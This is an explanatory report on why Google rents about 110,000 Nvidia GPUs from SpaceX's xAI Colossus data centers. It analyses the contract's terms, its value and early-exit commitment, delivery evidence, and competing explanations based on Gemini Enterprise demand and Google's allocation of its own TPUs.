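# Why Google rents computing power from SpaceX's xAI data centers despite owning TPUs and data centers of its own

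## The agreement and the companies behind it

On June 5, 2026, Google agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, for $920 million a month. SpaceX had absorbed Musk's AI company xAI earlier in the year and develops the Grok models, which compete with Google's Gemini. Google already designs its own AI chips and runs one of the largest fleets of data centers in the world.

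### Compute, chips and what they do

In the AI industry, "compute" means the computing power needed to build and run AI models. Companies measure it in chips, chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) or the electrical power the chips draw, which is why people describe the size of an AI data center in megawatts or gigawatts. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Most AI compute comes from graphics processing units, or GPUs, chips originally designed to draw images on screens. They perform many simple calculations at once, which is also what neural networks need. Nvidia, an American chip designer, sells most of the GPUs that AI companies use. Google's alternative is the tensor processing unit, or TPU, which it designs mainly to multiply large tables of numbers, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's running time. Google runs its own products on TPUs,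 rents them to cloud customers and, since 2026, also sells them as complete systems. Engineers have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips before it will run well on TPUs, so the two kinds of chip are only partly interchangeable.

AI companies use these chips for training and inference. Training produces a model and takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Inference, or serving, is running the finished model to answer users' requests. A single answer takes very little compute, but inference runs continuously, and the total rises with the number of users and how much each of them asks for. A company short of chips can postpone a training run more easily than it can delay answering its customers' requests.

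### The companies

Google LLC, Alphabet's main subsidiary, signed the contract. Its Google Cloud business rents computing power and software to other companies. One of its products is Gemini Enterprise, a subscription platform for AI agents in large organizations. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, develops the Gemini models, which run in Gemini Enterprise, Google's search engine and its consumer apps. When the deal became public, a Google Cloud spokesperson attributed it to customer demand.

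SpaceX launches rockets and runs the Starlink satellite internet service. Its AI business came from xAI, which Musk founded in 2023. xAI developed the Grok chatbot and later took over the social network X. On February 2, 2026, SpaceX announced that it was acquiring xAI in a deal that valued the combined company at $1.3 trillion, according to the financial data firm PitchBook (2026). The acquisition also made SpaceX the operator of some very large data centers.

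Those data centers are together called Colossus. xAI built the first, Colossus 1, in Memphis, Tennessee, and a second, Colossus II, in the same area. The Free Press Journal put Colossus 1 at more than 220,000 Nvidia processors and 300 megawatts. For the whole fleet, SpaceX (2026) reported on its August earnings call 1.4 gigawatts of "nameplate" compute (the rated power of the installed equipment) at the end of June, up from 1 gigawatt three months earlier and 0.4 gigawatts the year before. By September 30 the figure was 1.7 gigawatts, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026).

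xAI built Colossus for Grok. In its prospectus, the document that describes a company to people who might buy its shares, SpaceX presented ownership of the data centers as an advantage for its own models, which it could train faster and more cheaply than if it had to depend on outside suppliers. The same prospectus, in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, also described renting part of the capacity to other companies. The first large tenant was Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Google came second, a few weeks later. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), writing in Fortune, estimated that the two contracts together could bring in about $26 billion, which is what their full monthly fees add up to over a year.

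### The terms

SpaceX disclosed the Google contract on the day the companies signed it. Because its stock-market listing was a week away, it used a free writing prospectus, a supplement that a company may publish while offering shares. SpaceX filed it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. Asianet Newsable reported that the contract appeared in the June 3 amendment to SpaceX's registration statement, but that amendment predates the signing by two days.

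According to SpaceX's summary of the contract, Google pays $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029. In the months before October, while SpaceX was still connecting the chips, Google paid a reduced fee for whatever capacity was ready. capefearadvisors, the author of a newsletter series on SpaceX's filings, noted that SpaceX did not state the amount of the reduced fee. Tesla North's *SpaceX Signs Massive $920 Million Monthly Cloud Deal With Google For AI* (2026) quotes the filing as saying that Google gets access to "approximately 110,000 NVIDIA GPUs, CPUs, memory, and other related components". CPUs are the general-purpose processors that feed data to the GPUs and coordinate them. The monthly fee therefore covers a working computer system, and dividing it by the number of GPUs gives the price of a GPU plus its share of the rest of the system.

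SpaceX had until September 30 to provide the agreed number of GPUs, with a grace period through the end of October. After that, according to the clause as Virginia Business quoted it, Google could "immediately terminate the agreement" or keep the GPUs that had arrived and pay proportionally less. If SpaceX had provided only 88,000 GPUs, or 80% of the total, Google could have ended the agreement or paid $736 million a month. The clause put the risk of late construction on SpaceX. Google needed that protection because it was renting to cover an immediate shortage, and chips that arrived a year late would have been of little use.

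From 2027, either side may also end the agreement without giving a reason, on 90 days' notice, which Verdict and Techstrong IT both described as written notice. SpaceX could therefore take its GPUs back for Grok, or for a tenant who pays more, about three months after telling Google.

Under the last term in SpaceX's summary, Google keeps ownership of its content, its AI models and the related data, along with the intellectual property rights in them. Such clauses are ordinary in cloud contracts, but this one matters more because Google may be running Gemini on machines that belong to the developer of Grok. The clause gives Google legal protection, but the summary doesn't mention technical safeguards, such as limits on who can access the machines or encryption of what Google stores on them.

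### What the contract is worth

News reports in June valued the deal at about $30 billion. Google would make 33 monthly payments of $920 million (three in October to December 2026, twelve each in 2027 and 2028, and six in January to June 2029), for a total of $30.36 billion. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) and capefearadvisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (2026) give the same figure, and the latter also lists the 33 months.

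Some outlets give other totals. Asianet Newsable reported $29.4 billion, and Alpha Spread's *SpaceX Signs $920 Million-a-Month Cloud Deal With Google* gave the term as 32 months. Both figures reflect the same mistake, since 32 payments come to $29.44 billion. It seems to come from subtracting October 2026 from June 2029 without counting the first month. The $38.7 billion in The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026) is in Singapore dollars. That article also misprints the start of payments as October 2025 instead of October 2026.

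More importantly, Google will pay the full $30 billion only if neither company ends the contract early, and either can do so long before 2029. Google's actual commitment is much smaller, and its exact size depends on how one reads a single sentence in the filing.

*SpaceX*, an analysis of the company's filings by robonomics, quotes the sentence on termination in full. It begins "After December 31, 2026" and says the agreement "may be terminated by either party upon 90 days' notice". The more natural reading is that neither party can give notice until the new year. If Google gave notice on January 1, 2027, the 90 days would end on April 1. By then Google would have paid the full fee for the six months from October through March, a total of $5.52 billion, plus the undisclosed amount for the ramp-up.

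But the wording could also mean that December 31 restricts when the contract ends, not when notice is given. In that case, Google could have given notice in early October, left on January 1 and paid the full fee for only three months, or $2.76 billion. SpaceX's summary does not settle which reading is correct, though the full contract presumably does. The difference hardly matters now, because notice given on December 5, 2026 would expire on March 5, less than four weeks before the earliest exit under the stricter reading. The fee for those weeks is about $800 million. No report suggests that either company has given notice.

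capefearadvisors made a similar calculation for both of SpaceX's large tenants. Anthropic's right to leave on 90 days' notice began when it signed, so its commitment at any moment is about three months' fees, or $3.75 billion. Adding Google's $5.52 billion gives a little over $9 billion, against a face value of about $75 billion for the two contracts. The newsletter treats the $9 billion as a ceiling, since Google would have owed less if SpaceX had failed to deliver. This seems right as an account of what the terms require. It is a poor forecast of what the tenants will pay, because a customer that still needs the chips in 2027 will presumably keep renting them.

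Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX counted $14.1 billion of new cloud services agreements in the second quarter, when it signed both Anthropic and Google. It is unclear how SpaceX calculated this figure, which matches neither the $9 billion nor the $75 billion. But it is much closer to $9 billion, which suggests that SpaceX did not treat the full term of these contracts as firm business either.

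The contract appears to commit Google for nearly three years, but it binds the company for about six months. This makes it hard to classify, because the terms would suit either a company that wanted temporary capacity or one that expected to stay until 2029 but wanted the option to leave early.

### Where the chips are, and whether they arrived

SpaceX did not name a site or chip model in its summary of the Google contract, though it had earlier named Colossus and Colossus II as the sites for Anthropic. On the August call, SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, said that the second quarter's cloud agreements provided capacity "at our Colossus and Colossus II sites". Google's agreement dates from that quarter, so its GPUs are probably at one or both of those sites.

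Google's rented GPUs are probably at Colossus II. iAfrica reported that Anthropic had rented all the available compute at Colossus 1, which would leave none for Google. Other estimates are consistent with that report. Quiroz-Gutierrez put Anthropic's total at roughly 325,000 GPUs, and if some 220,000 of those fill Colossus 1, about 105,000 must be elsewhere. robonomics independently estimated that Anthropic had about 95,000 GPUs at Colossus II, assumed that Google's 110,000 were there too, and concluded that the two tenants had taken around 40% of the site's 550,000 GPUs. SpaceX was also training Grok 5, its next model, at Colossus II when it published its prospectus. If robonomics is right, Google is renting machines in the same complex where SpaceX is developing a rival to Gemini. This location is inferred from third-party counts, and neither Google nor SpaceX has confirmed it.

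A larger gap is that the generation of the chips is unknown. Nvidia's successive models differ severalfold in speed, and they also differ in power draw. "110,000 GPUs" is therefore a loose measure of how much compute Google is getting, which also makes it hard to judge whether $920 million is a high price. Power gives a rough sense of scale. Colossus 1 draws about 1.4 kilowatts per processor, including the equipment around it. At that rate, Google's share would need about 150 megawatts, or more if the chips are newer models. That is roughly a tenth of the 1.7 gigawatts SpaceX had at the end of September.

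It is also unclear whether SpaceX met the September 30 deadline. The company published its third-quarter results on October 20, while the grace period was still running. In *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, Gerut (2026) reported revenue of $7.56 billion for the AI segment, up from $2.56 billion the quarter before, and listed Google among the companies leasing capacity, but did not say how many GPUs Google had received.

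Third-quarter revenue is weak evidence of whether SpaceX delivered on time. Google owed only the reduced fee until October, so even an on-time delivery would have added little. The $5 billion increase also had other causes. Anthropic began paying its full fee of $3.75 billion a quarter, and SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, a maker of AI coding software, added revenue. The fourth quarter will be more informative, because Google's full fee should then contribute $2.76 billion. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026), published in late November, attributes more than half of SpaceX's revenue to the two tenants. That appears to be an overstatement, because the whole AI segment, which also includes Grok and X, brought in 52% of revenue in the third quarter.

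Events after the grace period ended provide better evidence. Google could have terminated the contract from the end of October, and it evidently did not. On November 28, EconoTimes' *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Computing Capacity for AI* (2026) described the June agreement as continuing until June 2029, with the fee and the number of GPUs unchanged. The article was prompted by Musk's statement that Google was interested in renting more. Popa's *Musk says Google wants more SpaceX computing power* (2026) and a Reuters report published by Deccan Chronicle as *Musk Says Google is Interested in Renting More Computing Capacity From SpaceX* (2026) carried the same statement a day later. SpaceX also had new equipment it could use to supply Google, since its total capacity rose by 0.3 gigawatts between June and September, about twice what Google's GPUs would need at the Colossus 1 rate.

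Google has most likely been paying the full fee, or close to it, since October, though none of this proves that all 110,000 GPUs were running on September 30. Musk is the seller and has an interest in reporting eager customers, and EconoTimes noted that no expanded agreement, price or timetable had followed. The November reports may just repeat the June figures, and they would probably read the same if SpaceX had fallen somewhat short and Google had accepted fewer GPUs for a lower fee. A serious failure seems unlikely, since a customer whose supplier had failed to deliver would have little reason to ask for more.

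### Three explanations

The deal has three proposed explanations, and more than one could be true. Google says demand for Gemini Enterprise grew faster than its data centers, so it needed "bridge capacity", meaning compute rented from others until its new buildings are ready. A second explanation is that Google had enough TPUs for the work but preferred to keep them for other uses and rented Nvidia chips instead. A third is that the deal was at least as much about finance as computing, because Google owned part of SpaceX and a famous tenant made SpaceX more attractive to investors just before its listing.

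## Google's account: customer demand outgrew its data centers

Google gives the simplest of the three explanations, which is that it needed bridge capacity for Gemini Enterprise. In its June statement, the company said demand for the product had exceeded its expectations.

Companies tend to be happy to report this kind of shortage, because it implies that customers want more than they can get. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), described it as "a sign of momentum and rapid adoption". But Google reported a shortage well before it signed with SpaceX, so it did not invent one to justify the deal.

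### The shortage before and after June

Alphabet warned in its *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), seven months before the deal, that supply would stay tight through 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Pichai Says Gemini App Has 650 Million Downloads*, Google Cloud's revenue had risen 34% in a year to $15.2 billion, and its backlog (signed contracts whose revenue it had not yet recognized) stood at $155 billion.

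By the next spring, Cloud's revenue growth had nearly doubled. In its *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), on April 29, Alphabet reported that Cloud revenue was up 63% and that the backlog had nearly doubled in a single quarter, to $462 billion. When an analyst asked Pichai how he divided scarce capacity among Google's businesses, he replied that Google was short of compute in the near term and that Cloud revenue "would have been higher if we were able to meet the demand".

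Five weeks before the SpaceX deal, Pichai told investors that Google had missed out on revenue. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for Google's account. He did not say how much revenue, or whether the customers had gone elsewhere or were still waiting.

In July, Alphabet (2026) reported that Cloud revenue had grown 82%. Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, said that demand still exceeded supply even though Google had added a great deal of capacity over three years. Google would therefore expand its use of other companies' data centers in the third quarter as a "bridging strategy" while it built more of its own. She expected this to put modest pressure on profit margins. The word "expand" implies that Google was already renting some capacity. The timing fits the SpaceX contract, since SpaceX was connecting Google's GPUs during that quarter.

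Outside observers mostly accepted that the demand was real. *Alphabet 2Q26* (Hsiao, 2026) said the July results had shifted investors' question from whether Alphabet could afford its data centers to whether it could build them fast enough. Alphabet's shares fell sharply after the October results, but few people blamed a lack of cloud customers. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) quoted the independent analyst Luke Lango, who thought investors were worried about how Alphabet would pay for its expansion, not about demand.

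On the October call, Thomas Kurian, the chief executive of Google Cloud, told investors that revenue had grown 103% to $30.7 billion. He spent most of his time on the business of selling TPUs, according to Haranas (2026) in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'*. Haranas's report does not mention the rented capacity that Ashkenazi had announced in July.

In a Big Technology Podcast interview published on October 20, Pichai said that Google plans its infrastructure two to three years ahead, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). The article's headline describes Cloud's capacity for 2027 as tightening, so the shortage had evidently not ended more than four months after the deal.

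### What the growth figures measure

Alphabet supported its account with figures for revenue, backlog and tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, the unit of text that language models process. The token figures below count what customers' own software sends to and receives from Google's models each minute.

| Results reported in | Cloud revenue | Growth over a year | Backlog | Tokens per minute |
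|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $15.2 billion | 34% | $155 billion | 7 billion |
| April 2026 | $20.0 billion | 63% | $462 billion | 16 billion |
| July 2026 | $24.8 billion | 82% | $514 billion | 22 billion |
| October 2026 | $30.7 billion | 103% | $567.7 billion | nearly 32 billion |

The last token figure comes from Pichai's published remarks on the October results. The last backlog figure covers all of Alphabet, so it is not strictly comparable with the others.

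These numbers show very fast growth, but they are weaker evidence of a shortage than they seem, because revenue and tokens measure only the demand that Google managed to serve. If Google had been unable to add capacity, both would have stayed flat, however many customers were waiting. To double Cloud's revenue in a year, Google must have found a lot of additional compute, but the figures don't show how much more it could have sold.

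The backlog reflects future demand, but much of it is for delivery years from now. In July, Ashkenazi expected to recognize just over half of the $514 billion as revenue within 24 months. That averages about $32 billion a quarter, roughly 30% more than Cloud's second-quarter revenue, but Cloud's revenue reached $30.7 billion in the third quarter. At that rate of growth, Google could probably honor its existing contracts. It would have more difficulty serving new customers, or existing ones who wanted more than they had signed for.

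The backlog also includes sales of TPU systems that customers install in their own data centers, which Alphabet began to count in April. For these sales, Google has to get the chips made but does not have to provide a building or electricity. Part of the jump to $462 billion came from this change, though Alphabet did not say how much. Ashkenazi said in July that ordinary cloud contracts made up the vast majority of the total.

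By October, at least one of the hardware-related contracts was large. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports from Alphabet's quarterly filing that the backlog included $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google holds a minority stake. Haranas described Crux AI as an infrastructure provider through which Google will offer TPU systems to customers. The contract is about 3% of the backlog, but if Google signed it during the third quarter, it accounts for nearly a third of the increase since July.

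The revenue figures also include sales of TPU systems. Alphabet called these sales "a meaningful contributor to revenue growth" in the third quarter, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Kurian said that growth without them was still very strong, but did not give a number. The 103% figure therefore overstates the growth of the business that runs in Google's own data centers.

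This will matter more in 2027, when Alphabet expects to recognize most of the revenue from the TPU systems it has already sold. Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September 2026. The company did not explain the increase in its release, but Ashkenazi said in July that it builds up inventory before delivering these systems.

Token counts avoid this problem because they leave out hardware sales. They grew about four-and-a-half-fold in a year, while Cloud revenue doubled. Compute use probably grew less than token counts, since chips and software also became more efficient. Pichai said in July that answers in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google's search engine, had never cost less to produce. He also reported heavy demand for the cheaper Flash versions of Gemini, which need less compute per token than the largest models. Alphabet rated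 its newest inference TPU at 80% more performance per dollar than the previous generation. But even if all of Google's chips had improved that much, serving these customers would have taken about two and a half times as much spending on chips as a year earlier.

### Why Google might have been caught out

Google warned in October 2025 that supply would be tight through 2026, and in June it said demand was higher than expected. It probably expected a shortage but underestimated its size.

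The best evidence that demand outgrew Google's data centers comes from customers who had already signed contracts. Large cloud customers usually commit to spending a minimum amount and pay for anything they use beyond it. Alphabet said in April that customers were outpacing their initial commitments by 45%, and in July that the figure had passed 50%. Pichai also said that Google uses its long-term deals to plan its investment. A company that plans partly from commitments will run short when customers use 50% more than they committed to. Google presumably allows for some overshoot, so the increase from 45% to more than 50% may matter more than the size of the overshoot itself.

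The delay between planning and building makes a forecasting error hard to correct. If Google plans two to three years ahead, it settled much of its mid-2026 capacity in 2023 or 2024. Google Cloud was growing at only 34% a year in the third quarter of 2025, so a plan that assumed growth of 82% or 103% would have looked reckless at the time. By the spring of 2026, when the error was clear, new buildings could not have been ready that year, and renting was one of the few options left.

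Gemini Enterprise is a plausible source of the error because agents' use of compute is hard to predict. A question to a chatbot usually takes one request, while an agent working through a task may call the model dozens of times. Kurian said on the October call that customers who build agents also buy ordinary computing power, storage for the agents' memories, and databases from which the agents draw information. A company's bill can therefore grow quickly even if it doesn't give the product to more employees.

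Usage did grow quickly. Paid monthly users of Gemini Enterprise rose 40% in the first quarter of 2026. In October Kurian said that customers who had been using it a year earlier had more than quadrupled their spending. Alphabet also reports that nearly 90% of the Fortune 100 (the hundred largest American companies by revenue) use the product, but that statistic is less useful for measuring growth. Alphabet gave the same figure in July and October, and it counts a company as a user regardless of how many agents the company has.

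These figures don't include Gemini Enterprise's revenue or its share of Google's compute. They are consistent with the claim that the product caused the shortage, but also with a general shortage that Google chose to attribute to its most promising business product.

Google could use SpaceX's chips for this purpose. Pichai said in July that Google uses both TPUs and GPUs to serve its models to cloud customers, and he named Gemini Enterprise as an example. Customers don't choose which chips process their Gemini requests, so Google can run the work on rented Nvidia GPUs and later move it to its own machines without asking customers to change anything.

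### The value of a customer over several years

Google could have responded to its shortage of compute by asking customers to wait. On the July call, after two analysts had raised the subject, Pichai explained why Google rented capacity instead.

Ross Sandler of Barclays mentioned the SpaceX deal and seemed to assume that Google had made it to release models faster. Pichai talked about Google's plans for Gemini and did not say what the rented chips were for. Mark Shmulik of Bernstein then asked where the shortage was worst, and Pichai discussed what he called "the bridge deal". He did not name SpaceX, but he almost certainly meant that deal.

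In his argument, a very large Cloud customer wants more compute than Google has free. Google rents the compute elsewhere, at a cost that Pichai said "may be very high" for a few months. As Google's new data centers open, it moves the customer's work to them and its costs fall. The customer keeps paying for years, and the profit over the whole contract is much larger than the early cost.

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose a customer offers to pay Google $100 million a month for five years. Serving the customer from Google's own data centers would cost $60 million a month, for a monthly profit of $40 million. Using rented chips would cost $130 million a month, for a monthly loss of $30 million. If Google rents for six months, it loses $180 million, then earns that back in four and a half months of serving the customer from its own chips. The table shows the results if the plan works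 and if it goes wrong in various ways.

| Invented case | Months on rented chips | Months on Google's chips | Total profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan works | 6 | 54 | $1,980 million profit |
| The customer leaves after a year | 6 | 6 | $60 million profit |
| The customer leaves when the rental ends | 6 | 0 | $180 million loss |
| Google's own capacity is 27 months late | 33 | 27 | $90 million profit |

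On these numbers, Google would make a small profit even in the last case, where it rents for 33 months, the full length of its SpaceX contract. This assumes the customer stays for five years. If the customer signed for only three, Google would have just three months of serving the customer on its own chips to recover its losses, and it would lose $870 million overall.

The example may also make renting look worse than it is. Pichai described the cost as high, but Ashkenazi expected only modest pressure on margins, and Google may be earning a thin profit on the rented chips. If the customer's payments cover the rent, Google gains from the first month, even if the customer later leaves.

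The table doesn't show what would have happened if Google had not rented. If the customer would have waited six months for Google's own capacity and then paid until the same end date, Google would have earned $2,160 million over the remaining 54 months without renting. In that case, the rental would have cost Google $180 million with no benefit in return. Pichai's argument works only for customers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere or bought much less.

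It is unclear how many such customers there were. Ashkenazi said that the rest of the industry was short of compute too, so a customer Google turned away might not have found a better offer. But a company that chooses a platform for its agents connects it to its data and security systems, and may be reluctant to switch later. Losing one for six months could therefore mean losing it for much longer. Google seems to have been worried about this, since Ashkenazi said that renting would let it keep adding customers.

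Better evidence that customers stay comes from Kurian, who said at a conference in September that five-year commitments make up most of the value of Google Cloud's infrastructure contracts (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud CEO*). He also said that Google's AI servers pay for themselves in less than two years on average. At that rate, a five-year customer on Google's own servers would bring in revenue for more than three years after the servers had paid for themselves, roughly the return Pichai was describing. But Kurian was talking about infrastructure contracts. Google named Gemini Enterprise as the reason for the deal, and subscriptions to it may be shorter.

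In June Google attributed the deal to Gemini Enterprise, a product that thousands of companies use, but in July Pichai spoke of supporting a few "very large customers". Both statements can be true, because a few companies may account for much of the product's use. Some of these customers may instead be renting computing power directly, in which case the June statement described only part of the deal's purpose.

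The weakest part of the argument is the customer's move to cheaper capacity. The example assumes that Google will have room for the customer after six months and that the space would otherwise be empty. If Google is still short of compute in 2027, its new data centers will fill up anyway, and it will have spent $180 million to replace one customer with another who pays about the same. A longer shortage therefore makes renting less likely to pay off later, even though it gives Google more reason to rent now.

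Google can partly answer this, because a customer that buys storage, databases and security software along with compute may be worth displacing another customer for. Google might also add capacity faster than demand grows. Alphabet said in July that new capacity was arriving sooner than planned. But Ashkenazi had also said that demand had stayed ahead of capacity through three years of expansion, and the October reporting on 2027 does not suggest that this was about to change.

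### Whether the deal is a bridge

A contract that can run until June 2029 is oddly long for a shortage of a few months. The best support for Google's account is its right to leave early, which limits its commitment to about six months at the full fee. Pichai spoke of accepting an "upfront six-month deal" to win a customer for several years. He may have meant six months only as an example, but it matches the length of Google's commitment.

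The contract's 2029 end date is also weak evidence of how long Google expected to need the chips. Like Anthropic's contract, Google's ends three years after signing, which suggests that SpaceX offered a standard term.

However, "bridge" could also describe the full term of the contract. If planning takes as long as Pichai says, a data center that Google began planning in June 2026 would open between the middle of 2028 and the middle of 2029. Google might need SpaceX for only a few months if it meant to rent until the buildings it had already started were ready, but for nearly the whole contract if it meant to rent until it had corrected its forecast and built enough data centers to match. The terms allow for both, and Google may not have known in June which it would need.

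What Google does in 2027 will better show whether the deal was a temporary bridge. If Google gives notice as its own data centers open, it was. Musk said in November that Google wanted more capacity, which, if accurate, suggests a longer arrangement. An expansion would not prove that Google's account of the original deal was false, because rising demand could explain it. But if Google keeps renting because demand continues to exceed its own capacity, SpaceX will have become a regular supplier.

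Google's account also omits its choice to give Google DeepMind's research first claim on compute. Pichai described this priority in the October interview and accepted that it can limit Cloud's sales in the near term. Google's data centers were too small for everything it wanted to do, but whether it had enough capacity for paying customers depended partly on how much it kept for itself.

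## The allocation view: Google keeps its TPUs for other uses

The second explanation of the deal starts from Google DeepMind's priority access to compute. According to this view, Google ran short of computing power for its cloud customers partly because it had committed its TPUs to training new models and to outside buyers, and it rented Nvidia GPUs for the remaining work. The shortage could still be genuine, but Google would have chosen whom it affected.

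### The order of priority

On the July earnings call, Pichai explained how Google divides its compute. It first sets aside what it needs to develop frontier models, the most capable models of their time. He called this "AGI development" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people). Search, YouTube and Cloud come next. Within Cloud, Google favors its data analytics and security products and serving its own models, which customers reach through Gemini Enterprise or Vertex AI, a platform for developers.

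Pichai separately discussed customers who want the chips themselves. He said Google increasingly looks for ways to put TPUs in those customers' data centers, or in other companies', so that it can keep as much of its available compute as possible for developing and serving its own models. His explanation comes close to the allocation view, although he was answering a question about TPUs and did not connect the policy to SpaceX.

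In April, before the deal, Alphabet told investors that its planning starts with the compute Google DeepMind needs for training, followed by long-range plans for Search, YouTube and Cloud. That order of priority made it predictable that a shortage would affect Cloud before DeepMind.

Google's stated reason for renting, Gemini Enterprise, is harder to explain. Serving Gemini to businesses ranks fairly high on Pichai's list, above renting out bare chips. If Google had followed the list strictly, it would have found TPUs for Gemini Enterprise and made the customers who rent TPUs wait. Google probably uses rented chips for whatever work is easiest to move, which need not be the work it values least. It can move Gemini Enterprise to GPUs itself, but a customer that has written its own programs for TPUs can't move to SpaceX's GPUs as easily.

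### What Gemini 4 needed

Gemini 4 was probably the largest new use of Google's TPUs in mid-2026. On July 22, Pichai said that Google had begun its "most ambitious pre-training run yet" for the model. Pre-training is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. Google trained earlier versions of Gemini on TPUs and presumably used them for this one too, but it has not said how many.

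Pichai did say why the run had to be large. Google was behind in some areas, and he named coding, especially by agents, as one that needed work. He thought the next generation of frontier models would need much larger base models, meaning the models that come out of pre-training. A common rule of thumb shows what that costs:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and for models that use only some of them at a time, the rule counts only those in use. Developers usually train larger models on more data, and doubling both the parameters and the data quadruples the computing needed for training. Serving a model takes roughly 2 operations per parameter for each token, so doubling the parameters also doubles the computing needed to produce an answer of the same length. A larger Gemini would therefore have increased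 Google's need for compute both during training and after release.

Google announced Argon, the first Gemini 4 model, on September 30, for use in coding, business work and cyber defense (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). A small group of cyber defense testers got it first (Schenck, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Google released it to developers and businesses on October 13, after what Reuters called months of delays (quoted in Slashdot, *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). On October 28, Google announced a stronger model, Carbon (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026). Carbon also went to selected security teams first, and Google opened it to all paying customers on November 10 (Franzen, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*, 2026).

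SpaceX had until September 30, the day Google announced Argon, to deliver all of Google's GPUs. Most of them probably arrived too late to free TPUs for the pre-training run under way in July, though the chips SpaceX connected over the summer may have helped a little. The reported delays suggest that Google had expected to finish Gemini 4 sooner, in which case it can't have been counting on a September delivery to help train it. The rented GPUs came at a much better time for serving the finished models, or for freeing TPUs to train their successors. Pichai told investors in July that Google planned to release models almost monthly, so the demand for training did not end with Gemini 4.

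Computing power for running Argon was tight as soon as the model came out. In NetEase's (网易) Chinese translation of the October earnings call, *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), Pichai said that use of Argon on Google's developer platform had grown 3.5 times as fast in its first week as use of Gemini 3 had, even though compute was limited. Google gives its own models high priority, so this suggests that the SpaceX chips did not end the shortage even for the products they were supposed to help.

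Google does not appear to have set its prices to ration compute. It launched Argon at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, with both rates due to double after November 30. It offered Carbon to developers at an introductory price below those of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, according to Franzen. A seller short of supply would normally charge more until demand fell. Google attracted extra demand during a shortage, which gives some support to the idea that it partly caused the shortage. But the discounts were temporary, and they follow the same reasoning as Pichai's defense of the bridge deal.

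### Who else gets TPUs

Ironwood, the seventh generation of TPUs, came into general use in late 2025. Google introduced two versions of the eighth generation in April 2026. Alphabet described TPU 8t as a training chip with three times the processing power of Ironwood, and TPU 8i as a chip for inference.

Anthropic is the largest known outside user of TPUs. Alphabet told investors in October 2025 that Anthropic planned to use up to one million of them (Alphabet, 2025). Anthropic expected the agreement to bring well over a gigawatt of capacity online during 2026. In April 2026, it announced another agreement, with Google and the chip company Broadcom, for several gigawatts of newer TPUs starting in 2027.

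These numbers are the best quantitative argument for the allocation view. Google's share of SpaceX's data centers needs something like 150 megawatts, and Anthropic's first TPU agreement alone covers about seven times that much. If Google had promised Anthropic 15% fewer chips, it might not have needed SpaceX. The comparison is rough, because the two kinds of chip do different amounts of work per watt and some of Anthropic's TPUs may have arrived late in the year. Anthropic was also short of compute and became SpaceX's largest tenant in May, so with fewer TPUs it would probably have tried to rent even more GPUs there. Google would then have changed which company rented from SpaceX without adding any compute to the industry. Google also had reasons to keep Anthropic supplied, since Alphabet owns part of it.

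Other customers are smaller. In April, Pichai named the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, the trading firm Hudson River Trading and the robot maker Boston Dynamics. He said trading firms in particular wanted TPUs in their own data centers. Google delivered its first TPU systems to customers' buildings in the second quarter of 2026. It is also placing TPUs in data centers that belong to neither Google nor the final user, and Pichai gave a project with the investment firm Blackstone as an example. Crux AI, the joint venture behind $16.8 billion of Alphabet's backlog, fits that description.

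A data center needs chips, electricity and a building with cooling, and a company can run out of any of them. Renting out a TPU uses up a different combination of Google's resources than selling one does.

| Arrangement | Takes a TPU | Takes Google's power and floor space |
|---|---|---|
| Google trains or serves Gemini on TPUs | Yes | Yes |
| A customer rents TPUs in Google's data centers | Yes | Yes |
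| Google sells a TPU system for a customer's building | Yes | No |
| Google puts TPUs in a partner's building | Yes | No |
| Google rents GPUs from SpaceX | No | No |

If Google had more TPUs than it had room and power for, it could sell the surplus without reducing its usable computing power. The sales would bring in money for chips that would otherwise have sat in a warehouse, and there would be no contradiction in selling TPUs while renting GPUs. But if Google had powered data centers without enough chips to fill them, it could have used every TPU it sold, and it may have had to rent GPUs to replace them.

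TPU sales can't explain much of the shortage in June. Deliveries had only just begun, so few TPUs had gone to other companies' buildings when Google signed with SpaceX. Google had been renting out TPUs in its own data centers for years, and those rentals are a more plausible cause.

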